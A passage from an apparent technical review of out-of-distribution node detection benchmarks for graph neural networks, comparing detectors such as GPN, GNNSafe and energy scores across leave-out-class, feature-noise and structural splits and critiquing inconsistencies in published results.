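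Tolloso and Bacciu keep the natural proportions of ID and OOD nodes, and the OOD share of their test nodes ranges from 19% on a co-authorship graph to 40% on Squirrel, a graph of Wikipedia pages. Their smallest test, on another Wikipedia graph, Chameleon, has only 180 OOD and 276 ID nodes, so an AUROC near 78% has a sampling error of about 2 points, according to a standard approximation that treats the nodes as independent. The best two detectors in their table for that graph are 1.4 points apart.

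The ratio does affect AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which many papers report alongside AUROC. Precision is the share of flagged nodes that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD nodes that the detector flags. A random ranking gets an AUPR about equal to the OOD share, which is 50% in a balanced test and 19% on the co-authorship graph, so an AUPR is hard to interpret without knowing that share.

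Comparing the AUPR with the OOD share can also show that a reported share is wrong. Zhao and colleagues give an OOD share of 45.1% for their physics co-author graph, where one of their scores has an AUROC of 61.8%, better than chance, but an AUPR of 25.9%. If 45.1% of the nodes were OOD, even the worst possible ranking would have an AUPR of about 27%, so this result cannot be based on the reported share. Stadler and colleagues also withhold two of the five classes on this graph and give a share of 18.18%, which would fit the numbers much better.

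### One name, several recipes

Later papers keep the name but change almost every step. They are often least clear about how they treat withheld nodes. Tolloso and Bacciu define the test as transductive, so the withheld nodes stay in the graph and only their labels are hidden. They also keep OOD nodes in the validation set and use validation AUROC to choose their own models' settings. Yu and colleagues write that withheld nodes are "excluded from the training set and are reintroduced during testing", which could mean either hiding the nodes' labels or deleting the nodes. The difference matters for their detector because part of its training loss applies to every node in the graph, labeled or not.

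Woodley and colleagues use the same label-masking definition for their citation and web graphs, and add what they call a strict version on two collections of driving scenes, ROAD and nuScenes. Each driving graph covers a few video frames, with one node per road user and one for the scene in each frame. They withhold two of the ten classes on ROAD (8 and 9) and two of the eight on nuScenes (6 and 7), and test on separate graphs. Their formulas exclude nodes in the withheld classes from the training loss, which hides their labels but leaves the nodes in the graph. A road user from a withheld class that appears in a training scene could therefore still pass its features to its neighbours.

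Papers also differ in which classes they withhold. Zhao and colleagues describe choosing them at random, while Tolloso and Bacciu always withhold the lowest-numbered classes. Yu and colleagues test five selections on most graphs: the last classes, the first classes and three random sets. They attribute the choice of the last classes to both earlier studies, although the 2020 description says the classes were chosen at random.

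The co-authorship graph Coauthor CS, with 18,333 computer scientists in 15 fields, shows how much the test setups can differ on the same data. All three papers in the table withhold four classes. The counts for the first two follow from the stated percentages and class totals.

| Paper | Withheld classes | Labeled training nodes | Test nodes | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stadler and colleagues | four, 41% of nodes | about 540 | about 14,700 | 10 splits × 10 starts |
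| Yu and colleagues, first selection | 11 to 14 | 220 | about 3,700 | 5 splits, 5 starts |
| Tolloso and Bacciu | 0 to 3 | 8,813 | 3,668 | 5 |

On this graph, Yu and colleagues report an AUROC of 95.09% for their detector, a small network that estimates total evidence from the internal representations of a trained GNN. Tolloso and Bacciu report 95.30% for an ensemble, but the ensemble had 40 times as many labels and was tested on different withheld classes, so we can't tell from these results which method is better.

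### Published numbers that cannot be compared

Graphs with similar or identical names sometimes differ. Cora and CoraML are different graphs, so the 87.6% that Zhao and colleagues report on Cora cannot be compared directly with GPN's 86.28% on CoraML. CiteSeer is a graph of 3,327 papers with 3,703 features in Stadler and colleagues' benchmark, but one of 4,230 papers with 602 features in Yu and colleagues' benchmark.

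The arXiv citation graph is a more serious case because the task itself changes. Stadler and colleagues use its 40 subject areas as classes and withhold 15. Tolloso and Bacciu sort the same 169,343 papers into five classes by publication year and withhold two. Papers from different years can share a topic and vocabulary, and they often cite each other. GPN's 74.82% therefore measures how well it detects unfamiliar subjects, while the credal model's 65.77% measures how well it detects unfamiliar periods.

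The same method can also get very different results on nominally the same graph. Zhao and colleagues report an AUROC of 93.4% for their detector on Amazon Photo, while Stadler and colleagues report 69.09% for their version of it. Both studies rank nodes by total evidence, so the choice of score doesn't explain the gap. One likely cause is the weight of the GKDE term, which Zhao and colleagues set to 0.1 for OOD detection and 0.001 for detecting misclassified nodes. Stadler and colleagues used 0.001 throughout, because they considered it unfair to tune a model separately for each task and because the larger weight reduced accuracy. Their 69.09% is much closer to the 64.0% that the original detector reached without the GKDE term. But the two studies also differed in the withheld classes, the number of labels and the version of the graph, so the weight may not explain the whole gap.

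Comparing methods within a single table is safer, provided that they all ran under the same conditions. Yu and colleagues reran 14 methods on their own splits. GPN, which ranked first on CoraML in its original benchmark, had an average rank of 9.4 on CoraML across the five class selections in the rerun, and 1.4 on Amazon Computers. The change on CoraML could come from the classes, the splits or the new training runs, and we can't separate these causes from the ranks alone.

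Comparisons within one table can also be wrong. Woodley and colleagues list an AUROC on Cora of 12.59% for the energy score and 88.85% for GNNSafe, which averages that score over neighbours. Two rounds of averaging are unlikely to turn a largely reversed ranking into a good one. Flipping the sign of the energy score would give 87.41%, close to GNNSafe's result, so the baseline was most likely entered with the wrong sign. A reader who took the table at face value would conclude that averaging adds 76 points on Cora, when the real gain may be between 1 and 2.

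## Replacing a node's features with noise

Papers from a withheld class can differ from the others in both their words and their citations, so a high AUROC in a leave-out-class test doesn't show which difference the detector relied on. The node-perturbation test replaces a paper's word features with random numbers but keeps its class and links. The experimenter then checks whether the paper's detection score rises and whether the classifier still predicts the right class.

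### The procedure

Stadler and colleagues alter one node at a time:

1. Train the classifier on the original graph.
2. Pick a random subset of nodes and record each node's detection score.
3. Replace all the features of one of these nodes with noise, leaving its links, every other node and the trained weights unchanged.
4. Run the classifier again and record that node's new score and predicted class.
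5. Restore the node's features and move on to the next one.
6. Compute AUROC, counting the altered nodes as OOD and the same nodes before alteration as ID. Also compute perturbed-node accuracy, the share of altered nodes that still get the correct class.

They use two kinds of noise. Bernoulli(0.5) noise marks each word in the vocabulary as present or absent by a fair coin toss. Standard normal noise draws each feature from a bell curve centred on 0, with about two-thirds of the values between −1 and 1. Stadler and colleagues describe the first as a small perturbation within the domain of word features and the second as an extreme one outside it.

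AUROC compares every altered node with every unaltered one, not just with its own earlier version. Suppose three papers score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 before the change and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 after it. Every score has risen, but the altered paper scores higher in only six of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 67%. A modest AUROC can therefore mean that noise raises every score, but by less than papers normally differ.

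Later studies instead compare noisy nodes with clean nodes in the same graph. *CUQ-GNN* (Damke and Hüllermeier, 2024) applies normally distributed noise to a random subset of the test nodes, while Fuchsgruber and colleagues alter half of the nodes. When many nodes are noisy at once, noise also reaches the clean group through the links. If half of all nodes are noisy, a clean node with four neighbours has a 94% chance of having at least one noisy neighbour. The one-at-a-time test avoids this because its clean scores come from an entirely clean graph.

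### Results on CoraML

The table gives Stadler and colleagues' results in percent. Where a cell has two AUROC values, the first is for the aleatoric score and the second for the epistemic score. GPN has only one accuracy for each kind of noise because it always predicts the class from the evidence averaged over the network.

| Method | Bernoulli: accuracy | Bernoulli: AUROC | Normal: accuracy | Normal: AUROC |
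|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPN, with network effects | 80.98 | 57.99 / 55.23 | 81.53 | 55.96 / 56.51 |
| GPN, without network effects (epistemic only) | – | 89.47 | – | 100.00 |
| GNN with energy score | 78.90 | 63.68 / 66.26 | 18.37 | 9.34 / 0.32 |
| GNN trained towards GKDE | 76.40 | 61.74 / 63.15 | 16.86 | 40.03 / 1.42 |
| Ensemble of 10 GNNs | 78.00 | 63.58 / 56.81 | 21.00 | 33.72 / 64.92 |
| GNN with dropout | 77.76 | 62.06 / 50.38 | 18.28 | 40.53 / 71.06 |

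Under normally distributed noise, GPN's score without network effects ranks every noisy paper above every clean one. Its score with network effects is close to chance, although GPN still classifies 81.53% of the noisy papers correctly. The GNN used with the energy score is a standard graph convolutional network (GCN). It classifies only 18.37% of the noisy papers correctly, little better than the 14% expected from guessing among seven fields. In pairs of one noisy and one clean paper, its energy score is higher for the noisy paper only about 3 times in 1,000.

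Stadler and colleagues report that GPN beats every baseline by at least 15 points under Bernoulli noise and 29 under normal noise. But the GPN score in that comparison uses only a paper's own words, while the baseline scores also use its neighbours. When both use the neighbours, GPN's epistemic score under Bernoulli noise (55.23%) is lower than the GCN's energy score (66.26%). Much of GPN's advantage in this test comes from having a separate score that uses only a node's own features.

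Normal noise is also of little use for comparing GPN designs. On validation papers, the feature-based score reached an AUROC of 100.00% with every number of flow layers and every encoder size that Stadler and colleagues tried. With Bernoulli noise, the results did vary by design. Increasing the number of flow layers from 10 to 16, the best setting for detecting this noise, raised the AUROC from 84.69% to 94.06%, but lowered the leave-out-class AUROC from 87.34% to 84.14% and accuracy on the clean graph from 81.57% to 75.88%.

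### Why noise can look familiar

The energy score ranks noise as more familiar than real papers mainly because large inputs tend to produce large logits. In a network that sets negative values to zero between layers, multiplying all features by 10 also multiplies the logits by 10, apart from the effect of constant terms.

Suppose a paper has logits of (2, 0, −1). Its energy is −2.2 and its most likely class has a probability of 84%. Multiplying the logits by 10 gives (20, 0, −10), with an energy of −20 and a top probability above 99.9999%. The paper now counts as very familiar under both the energy score and MSP, although multiplying the logits added no evidence about its field.

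Replacing a paper's features with normal noise makes them much larger. A CoraML paper with 50 words has a feature vector of Euclidean length about 7, while normal noise over the 2,879-word vocabulary has a length of about 54. In a plain average over a noisy paper and its five neighbours, the noise contributes a vector of length 9 and each neighbour one of length 1.2. The noise can therefore largely determine both the predicted class and the confidence in it.

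Fuchsgruber and colleagues prove a related result about the energy score. They consider the list of numbers z that the classifier computes just before its last layer. If energy measured familiarity as a probability density does, exp(−E(z)) would have a finite total over all possible z, so that dividing by the total would give a density. The last layer computes each logit as w_c · z + b_c, so

exp(−E(z)) = Σ_c exp(w_c · z + b_c)

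For any class c, w_c · z is at least 0 on at least half of the space, so the sum there is at least exp(b_c), a positive constant. That half has infinite volume, so the integral of the sum is infinite, and no rescaling can turn the energy score into a density concentrated around the training data.

Energy falls without limit in directions where at least one logit keeps growing, but it rises where all of them fall, so the proof doesn't imply that every distant point looks familiar. As a rough guide, if each of seven logits were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, all seven would fall in only 1 of 128 directions, and most large random inputs would look familiar.

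GEBM counters this with its penalty for distance from the training classes. The penalty grows with the square of the distance, while the logits grow only in proportion to it, so the penalty always outweighs them at large enough distances. In Fuchsgruber and colleagues' comparison of GEBM's components under normal noise, AUROC was 1.4% without the distance penalty and 89.8% with it. A version with the penalty that used only each node's own features reached 99.7%, close to the result for GPN, a quite different model.

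GPN has a similar guarantee. Stadler and colleagues prove that, for almost any features and under mild conditions on the encoder, a node's feature evidence approaches zero as its features are scaled up without limit. The 100% under normal noise is consistent with this theorem. But the theorem covers only the limit, and they state that it guarantees nothing for unfamiliar features close to the training data.

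Ensembles and dropout do better than the energy score under normal noise because their epistemic scores measure disagreement between several predictions. Each prediction may be confident, but the networks often extrapolate to different classes. Two scores from the same model can also reach opposite extremes. *Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty in Node Classification Through Information Growth* (Meneghini, Ferrini and colleagues, 2026) reports that for Zhao and colleagues' detector on PubMed under normal noise, the aleatoric score has an AUROC of 0.1% and the epistemic score has an AUROC of 100%.

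### Why the score can't simply be reversed

An AUROC of 0.32% becomes 99.68% if the ranking is reversed, so the energy score contains information about the noise. A sign error that caused this result would also reverse the results of the other tests, but the same score with the same sign gets 83.15% for withheld classes and 66.26% for Bernoulli noise.

Reversing it would lower those two results to 16.85% and 33.74%. To choose the right direction, a user would have to know in advance which kind of OOD node would appear, but a detector is supposed to work without that knowledge. A user could instead flag energies above or below the range seen on ID nodes. This needs no OOD examples and would probably catch normal noise, but it is a different detector, so the AUROC of the original score doesn't measure its performance.

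The reversal is also weaker when many nodes are noisy. Fuchsgruber and colleagues report 25.7% for the plain energy score on CoraML when half the nodes are altered. One likely reason is that the noise also lowers the energy of clean neighbours, which makes noisy and clean nodes more alike.

### Detecting the noise or repairing the prediction

GPN's near-chance AUROC with network effects fits the model's accuracy, so it is not necessarily a failure. GPN correctly classifies 81.57% of CoraML's clean validation papers and 81.53% of papers with normal noise. If the neighbours supply enough evidence to recover the right field, the classifier's confidence in its prediction should not fall. Stadler and colleagues make the same argument about the poor AUROCs of scores with network effects.

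A short calculation shows what the AUROC would be if the score measured only whether a prediction is wrong. Let e_noisy and e_clean be the error rates on the noisy and clean papers. A score of 1 for every wrong prediction and 0 for every correct one would have

AUROC = 1/2 + (e_noisy − e_clean) / 2

This perfect error detector gets 50% when noisy and clean papers are equally likely to be misclassified, and 80% when accuracy falls from 80% on clean papers to 20% on noisy ones. GPN's 56.51% is therefore close to what a good error detector would achieve on GPN's predictions. The GCN's 0.32% is bad by either standard, since its predictions are mostly wrong and its energy score ranks the wrong ones as safer than the correct ones.

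Someone maintaining the database may want to find the corrupted record even if its predicted field is right. GPN's score without network effects suits that purpose, while its score with network effects suits a user who only needs to know whether to trust the prediction. No single score can serve both perfectly, because a paper with noisy features and a correctly predicted field should rank high for the maintainer and low for the user.

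GPN can repair predictions because a noisy paper has almost no feature evidence and so contributes little to the average, which also protects its neighbours' predictions. When Stadler and colleagues added normally distributed noise to 80% of the papers, GPN's accuracy fell by less than 5%, while the baselines lost more than 50% with only 20% of the papers noisy. The baselines also became more certain as their accuracy fell.

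High accuracy on perturbed nodes is not in itself evidence of good uncertainty estimates, because a model may classify those nodes correctly from their neighbours. A version of GPN that ignores the links classifies only 52.24% of the clean validation papers correctly, so GPN depends heavily on neighbours even without noise. In Damke and Hüllermeier's normal-noise test, the GKDE baseline has an accuracy of 71.96%. It uses only graph distances to labeled papers, not the papers' words, so the noise doesn't affect its predictions. It can't detect the noise either, and its AUROCs are close to chance, between 48% and 51%.

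In Fuchsgruber and colleagues' table, each method has the same accuracy under both kinds of noise (75.8% for the GCN). These accuracies are unlikely to have been measured on the perturbed nodes, since Stadler and colleagues' GCN had 78.90% accuracy under one kind of noise and 18.37% under the other.

Damke and Hüllermeier's table has the opposite problem. In a column labeled ID accuracy, it gives GPN 17.86% on CoraML under normal noise, far below Stadler and colleagues' 81.53%. A variant called LOP-GPN, which averages the neighbours' Dirichlet distributions instead of their counts, gets 81.74%. The number of noisy papers can't easily explain GPN's low figure, because GPN lost little accuracy in Stadler and colleagues' test with 80% of the papers noisy. The two studies may have used different settings, or one of the figures may be wrong.

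The discrepancy affects how to interpret the detection results. Damke and Hüllermeier report an AUROC of 96.59% for GPN's total uncertainty, the entropy of its expected class probabilities. If GPN mislabels more than four in five noisy papers, high uncertainty about them is appropriate. If it labels four in five correctly, the same AUROC would mean that GPN is much less certain about noisy papers than about unaltered ones, despite usually being right about them.

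### Is Bernoulli noise small?

CoraML's vocabulary has 2,879 words, and Bernoulli(0.5) noise marks about 1,440 of them as present, compared with 50 in an average paper and 176 in the longest. The noise removes about half of a typical paper's words and adds around 1,415 others.

The number of words in a noisy paper varies little, with a standard deviation of 27, so even 176 words would be 47 standard deviations below the average. Flagging every paper with more than 176 words would therefore get an AUROC of essentially 100% without a model, compared with 89.47% for GPN's feature-based score.

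How large the change is depends on the graph:

| Graph | Vocabulary | Average words per node | Words after Bernoulli noise | GPN's AUROC without network effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML | 2,879 | 50 | about 1,440 | 89.47% |
| CiteSeer | 3,703 | 32 | about 1,850 | 80.06% |
| Coauthor CS | 6,805 | 60 | about 3,400 | 97.84% |
| Amazon Photos | 745 | 259 | about 373 | 75.24% |

On Amazon Photos, noise raises the average word count by only 44%, and at least one real product has all 745 words, so counting words would not separate the groups perfectly. Calling the perturbation small is more reasonable here. GPN's AUROC is lowest on this graph, but the size of the change doesn't fully determine AUROC. CiteSeer has a larger relative increase than CoraML but a lower AUROC.

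Bernoulli noise is also large when measured by the length of the feature vector. On CoraML this length is about 38, compared with 54 for normal noise and 7 for a typical paper. Yet the GCN classifies 78.90% of the papers correctly under Bernoulli noise and only 18.37% under normal noise, so raw length can't explain the whole difference in accuracy.

Preprocessing is one possible explanation. Programs often divide each paper's features by their total so that long and short texts have comparable values. Each word in an ordinary 50-word paper then has a value of 0.02, while each word in a Bernoulli paper has a value of about 0.0007. The noisy feature vector would have a length of 0.026, compared with 0.14 for the ordinary paper. The noise would therefore contribute little, and the neighbours would largely determine the predicted field, which is consistent with the GCN's high accuracy and the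 modest rise in its energy score. Normal noise has positive and negative values that largely cancel in the total, so dividing by the total would not shrink those features in the same way. If this explanation is right, "small" refers to the size of the features after scaling, not to how much the text changed.

### What corruption the noise resembles

Noise drawn from a normal distribution gives a paper values such as −0.7 or 1.3 for the word "gene", when the only valid values are 0 and 1. The result resembles a file-format error or data from the wrong source. Checking that every feature is 0 or 1 would find all such papers, so a detector's score of 100% shows mainly that it doesn't fail on invalid inputs. This is still worth testing, because the energy score does fail on them.

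The comparison changes when features are continuous. In OGBN-Arxiv, each paper has 128 numbers computed from its text instead of a list of words, so negative and fractional values are common. The GCN still classifies 51.30% of the papers correctly under normal noise, and its energy score has an AUROC of 48.53%, close to chance instead of close to zero. GPN's feature-based score gets 95.54%. On such a graph, normal noise could represent a fault in the program that converts text into numbers. Fuchsgruber and colleagues likewise note that normal noise stays within the feature domain on graphs without word-presence features.

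Bernoulli noise has no obvious counterpart in a citation database. It gives a record about half of the vocabulary, which might happen in real data if someone merged hundreds of abstracts into one. The odd CoraML records that GPN picked out, such as "Internal Report 97-01", tend to have too few useful words. A missing or truncated abstract would also reduce the number of words, whereas the noise increases it.

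Fuchsgruber and colleagues also test noise closer to scrambled text. They draw each word with the frequency it has in the dataset, so a noisy CoraML paper has about 50 words on average, but the words don't share a topic. On this noise, GEBM's AUROC is 77.1%, the plain energy score's is 67.1% and GNNSafe's is 56.9%. GEBM's AUROC is 94.5% on Bernoulli(0.5) noise, and the drop suggests that part of its success there came from the unusual amount of text. A test with a fixed feature length would rule out this effect.

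A mix-up of two records would be harder to detect. Suppose a theory paper receives the abstract of a paper on genetic algorithms. The swapped abstract has an ordinary word count and vocabulary, and GPN's feature-based score would probably be high, but for the wrong field. The error would show only in the conflict with the papers it cites. Such conflict counts as aleatoric uncertainty in GPN and raises one of GEBM's three energies. Random noise doesn't test either response, because the altered features don't resemble those of any real paper.

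## How neighbouring nodes help or hurt detection

When a paper in a citation graph has noisy features, averaging over its neighbours makes it almost undetectable. But averaging raised GPN's AUROC by 5 to 15 points in leave-out-class tests. Whether it helps depends on how often out-of-distribution nodes link to each other.

### A worked example

*Open-World Lifelong Graph Learning* (Hoffmann, Galke and Scherp, 2023) averages detection scores with GNNSafe's rule, but its α weights the neighbours' mean instead of the node's own score. The example below uses this version with α = 0.5, so a node's new score is half its own score plus half its neighbours' mean.

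Suppose a detector's scores average 0.6 for OOD nodes and 0.4 for ID nodes, and each score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The difference between a random OOD score and a random ID score then has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of √2 × 0.2, or 0.283. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is Φ(0.2 / 0.283) = Φ(0.71) = 76%, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

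Now give every node 10 neighbours, of which an exact share p is on the node's own side of the ID/OOD divide.

1. An OOD node's neighbours have an average score of 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p. Half of its own 0.6 plus half of this gives 0.5 + 0.1p. The same steps give 0.5 − 0.1p for an ID node, so the gap between the groups is 0.2p.
2. The node's own half contributes a noise variance of 0.5² × 0.2² = 0.01. The neighbours' half contributes 0.5² × 0.2² / 10 = 0.001, because independent errors partly cancel in a mean. The total is 0.011, a standard deviation of 0.105.
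3. The AUROC is Φ(0.2p / (√2 × 0.105)), which is about Φ(1.35p).

| | Gap between means | Noise | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before averaging | 0.20 | 0.200 | 76% |
| p = 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.105 | 89% |
| p = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.105 | 75% |
| p = 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.105 | 61% |

Averaging nearly halves the noise whatever the neighbours are. When p is 0.9, the gap between the groups stays almost intact, so they overlap much less. When p is 0.2, the gap shrinks to a fifth of its size, which outweighs the reduction in noise. The two effects balance when p is about 0.52.

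Giving the neighbours all the weight (α = 1) would increase both the possible gain and the possible harm. AUROC would be 96% for p = 0.9 but only 9% for p = 0.2, because at p = 0.2 most of an OOD node's new score would come from ID nodes, and most of an ID node's from OOD nodes.

Assuming independent noise overstates the benefit of averaging. A GNN has already mixed the features of linked nodes, so their scores tend to be wrong in the same direction. If a node and all its neighbours shared the same error, averaging would leave the noise at 0.2, and even p = 0.9 would give an AUROC of 74%, slightly worse than no averaging.

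Hoffmann and colleagues' results suggest that real neighbours share errors. With p at 0.9, the best α in the example would be about 0.9, or about 0.8 if each node had four neighbours, as is typical of Cora. But the best values Hoffmann and colleagues found on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed were mostly between 0.2 and 0.6.

### Class homophily and ID/OOD mixing

The share p depends only on whether linked nodes are both ID or both OOD. Cai and colleagues stress that this differs from class homophily, because two linked nodes of different known classes are both ID.

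A graph could have four classes, with theory papers linked only to rule-learning papers and neuroscience papers only to mathematics papers. No link joins two papers of the same class, so edge homophily is 0. If the experimenter withholds neuroscience and mathematics, every link joins two withheld papers or two retained ones, and averaging over neighbours works as well as it can. If the experimenter withholds neuroscience and theory instead, every link joins a withheld paper to a retained one, even though the graph and its homophily are the same.

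A leave-out-class split puts all nodes of a class on the same side, so the share of links that join nodes on the same side is at least as high as edge homophily. On Cora, that share is at least 81%, whichever classes the experimenter withholds. Hoffmann and colleagues' figures imply a minimum of 80% on PubMed and 74% on CiteSeer.

This guarantee covers the graph as a whole and may fail for a small withheld class. If only 5% of the links involve OOD nodes and all of those links lead to ID nodes, 95% of the links still join nodes on the same side. Computing the same-side share separately for ID and OOD nodes therefore helps. If these shares are p_ID and p_OOD, the gap after averaging in the example becomes 0.1 × (p_ID + p_OOD).

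Under random linking, these two shares add up to about 1. In a graph where 10% of the nodes are OOD, about 90% of an ID node's neighbours would be ID, and about 10% of an OOD node's neighbours would be OOD. The gap is then 0.1 and the AUROC about 75%, as with p = 0.5. To gain from averaging, OOD nodes need somewhat more OOD neighbours than random linking would give them, but not a majority.

A graph can also be homophilic while its OOD nodes are scattered at random. On synthetic graphs like this, Cai and colleagues found that averaging lowered the energy score's AUROC from 60.8% to 58.6%.

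### GRASP's condition

Ma and colleagues, who developed GRASP, derive such a condition from a model in which two nodes link with probability q_same if they are on the same side and q_cross if they are on opposite sides. Averaging is likely to help when q_same is much larger than q_cross, and likely to be useless or harmful when the two are similar or q_cross is larger.

Their formal theorem takes groups of N ID and N OOD test nodes whose mean scores differ in the right direction. It requires

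q_same − q_cross > 1/N

Multiplying by N turns the condition into a count: on average, a node must have at least one more neighbour in its own group than in the other. If so, replacing each node's score with the sum of its neighbours' scores is unlikely to shrink the gap between the two groups' mean scores by more than a small amount.

A wider gap between sums doesn't guarantee a better ranking, however. If six of the 10 neighbours in the earlier example are on a node's own side and four are on the other, the condition holds, since 6 − 4 is more than 1. The sums average 5.2 for OOD nodes and 4.8 for ID nodes, so the gap doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. But the noise more than triples, from 0.2 to 0.63, so AUROC falls from 76% to 67%. The theorem is based on the right feature of the graph, but its threshold is too low to serve as a rule for when to average.

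Ma and colleagues illustrate the two cases with graphs of six nodes. In the first, most links join in-distribution nodes to out-of-distribution ones, and one round of averaging over neighbours raises the error rate from 0 to 100%. In the second, most links join nodes of the same kind, and averaging lowers the error rate from 33% to 16%, or from two mistakes to one.

A second theorem explains why GRASP adds links among training nodes. Suppose a group of training nodes has more links to ID test nodes than to OOD test nodes. Adding links within the group raises every member's total, and a second round of summing passes the increase on to the test nodes in proportion to their links with the group, so ID test nodes gain more. The theorem assumes that scores are non-negative and higher for more familiar nodes, as with the top softmax probability. The theorem fits the earlier finding that adding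 links among the best-connected half of the training nodes gave a much higher AUROC than adding them among the worst-connected half.

Another approach, which Cai and colleagues call EDBD, reduces averaging across suspicious links by giving a link more weight when its two nodes have similar energies. In the worked example, this would help only a little. Cutting every link whose two nodes have scores more than 0.2 apart would remove 58% of the harmful links between opposite sides, but also 48% of the useful links within the same side. The method needs scores that already separate the groups fairly well.

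### Results on heterophilic graphs

Tolloso and Bacciu ran leave-out-class tests on four heterophilic graphs. Two contain Wikipedia pages sorted by traffic (Chameleon and Squirrel), and two contain papers or patents sorted by date (ArXiv and Patents). They also used a co-authorship graph and Reddit2, in which two posts are linked if the same user commented on both. The table gives AUROC in percent. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for the aleatoric score and the second for the epistemic score.

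| Graph | Energy | GNNSafe | Ensemble | CredalLJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 58.25 | 50.42 | 74.00 / 30.22 | 72.37 / 77.67 |
| Squirrel | 44.47 | 35.88 | 58.32 / 59.13 | 73.89 / 77.04 |
| ArXiv, by year | 50.16 | 35.30 | 58.20 / 65.45 | 65.77 / 63.79 |
| Patents, by date | 43.33 | 27.35 | 48.23 / 60.35 | 70.78 / 60.06 |
| Coauthor CS | 94.47 | 94.82 | 95.30 / 94.81 | 86.58 / 70.88 |
| Reddit2 | 43.93 | 61.99 | 58.84 / 72.09 | 66.35 / 67.31 |

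GNNSafe's AUROC is 8 to 16 points lower than the plain energy score's on the four heterophilic graphs, 0.4 points higher on Coauthor CS and 18 points higher on Reddit2. These differences roughly show the effect of averaging scores over neighbouring nodes. Tolloso and Bacciu attribute the drop on heterophilic graphs to GNNSafe's reliance on homophily.

That explanation fits Chameleon, where AUROC falls to chance, but it doesn't fully account for results far below chance. In the worked example, links between the two groups pull their means together, which moves AUROC towards 50% but never past it. A fall from 43% to 27% looks more like the effect of links within each group strengthening a ranking that was already reversed. If the means in the example were swapped, AUROC would start at 24% and fall to 11% when p is 0.9.

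The date-based graphs make this plausible. When the classes are dates, the lowest-numbered ones, which Tolloso and Bacciu withhold, would normally be adjacent periods. A patent that cites one from the neighbouring period lowers class homophily, but both patents may be in withheld classes or both in retained ones. GNNSafe would reach 72.65% on Patents if its ranking were reversed, more than CredalLJ's best score, though a user couldn't know in advance to reverse it.

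The simple model doesn't explain every result in the table. Averaging raises detection on Reddit2 from below chance to above it, and lowers detection on ArXiv from chance to well below it. Neighbours' scores on these graphs must contain information that a node's own score lacks, for instance because OOD nodes link to an unusual selection of ID nodes.

CredalLJ, the credal network that combines the representations from every GNN layer, has the highest AUROC on all four heterophilic graphs in Tolloso and Bacciu's comparison, but only if the better of its two scores is used for each graph. The epistemic score is better on the two Wikipedia graphs and the aleatoric score on the other two, so a user would have to choose between them without labeled OOD nodes. A simpler version that uses only the last layer's representation comes within about 2 points on all four graphs. Most of CredalLJ's advantage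 therefore seems to come from its credal output and training, and less from keeping information that message passing blurs. On Coauthor CS, CredalLJ is almost 9 points behind the ensemble.

Woodley and colleagues extend the comparison to two more heterophilic graphs. On roman-empire, GNNSafe gets 50.28%, while their random-set network gets 69.58% and a score based on distance from the training classes gets 67.26%, so other methods can detect the withheld words. On Amazon-Ratings, a graph of products sorted by average rating, no detector exceeds 53%. No score separates the groups there even before averaging, so averaging has no signal to strengthen. Woodley and colleagues also mention a criticism of Chameleon and Squirrel, which contain duplicate nodes that leak test information into training. High scores on those two graphs are therefore weaker evidence than high scores on the others.

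In *Decoupled Graph Energy-based Model for Node Out-of-Distribution Detection on Heterophilic Graphs* (2025), Cai and colleagues describe a detector called DeGEM. An encoder summarises a node's surroundings, up to several links away, as a list of numbers, and a separate network learns to give low energy to lists typical of ID nodes. The links therefore affect the lists that DeGEM scores, but it doesn't need to average the scores across linked nodes afterwards. In one test, AUROC reached 99.9% while ID accuracy was only about 55%, which suggests that such a detector can work even where the classifier does badly.

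### Splitting nodes by their links

All these tests define OOD nodes by class. *Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection Goes Neighborhood Shaping* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead defines them by their position in the graph. One of its measures, triangleness, is the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are linked to each other. For example, an author's five co-authors form 10 pairs, and if three of those pairs have published together, the author's triangleness is 0.3.

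On Coauthor CS, authors above 0.39 count as ID and those at or below 0.18 are the OOD test nodes. The authors in between serve as example OOD nodes in training. Bao and colleagues choose these limits so that each group has about a third of the nodes. They build similar splits from three other measures:

- squareness, which reflects how often two neighbours of a node share another neighbour;
- cliqueness, the number of maximal fully connected groups that contain the node;
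- closeness, which is higher when a node is fewer steps away from the others.

The table gives AUROC in percent on Coauthor CS. OE, GNNSafe++ and TopoOOD (the detector Bao and colleagues propose) all train on the example OOD nodes, but OE doesn't average its scores over links.

| How the nodes are split | MSP | OE | GNNSafe++ | TopoOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld classes | 94.88 | 96.04 | 97.89 | 99.32 |
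| Triangleness | 71.31 | 73.42 | 54.83 | 95.73 |
| Squareness | 78.33 | 75.87 | 70.91 | 97.94 |
| Cliqueness | 64.44 | 69.96 | 93.36 | 99.96 |
| Closeness | 58.45 | 90.77 | 95.51 | 97.35 |

GNNSafe++ scores 97.89% when the split withholds classes but only 54.83% when it is based on triangleness, where even plain MSP does better. Averaging over neighbours doesn't fail on every structural split, though, since GNNSafe++ beats OE by 23 points on the cliqueness split and by 5 on the closeness split.

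ID/OOD mixing may explain the pattern. Two linked authors can differ by at most one step in their distance to any third author, so closeness changes gradually along links, and authors with low closeness tend to have neighbours like themselves. Triangleness has no such constraint, so an author with few co-authors who are linked to each other can easily work with someone from a close-knit group. Bao and colleagues don't report the share of same-side links for each split, which would test this explanation directly.

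TopoOOD also averages scores over neighbours, but its scores measure disagreement between linked nodes, whereas GNNSafe++ averages each node's own energy. For each node, TopoOOD scales the logits of nearby nodes by their number of links and adds up the squared differences between linked nodes. It then averages these sums over neighbours with GNNSafe's rule, for 5 to 50 rounds depending on the test. The proof that the sums are higher on average for OOD nodes also assumes that ID nodes have more ID nodes around them than OOD nodes do.

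The near-perfect results need some caution because the split is a formula applied to the links, so a program that computed triangleness would reach 100% without any model. TopoOOD sums over nearby links, which gives it fairly direct access to the same structure, and it learns from the training examples which way to rank the nodes. An author with low triangleness may also work in a familiar field, so flagging that author wouldn't help someone looking for new fields.

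### How far citation graphs reward smoothing

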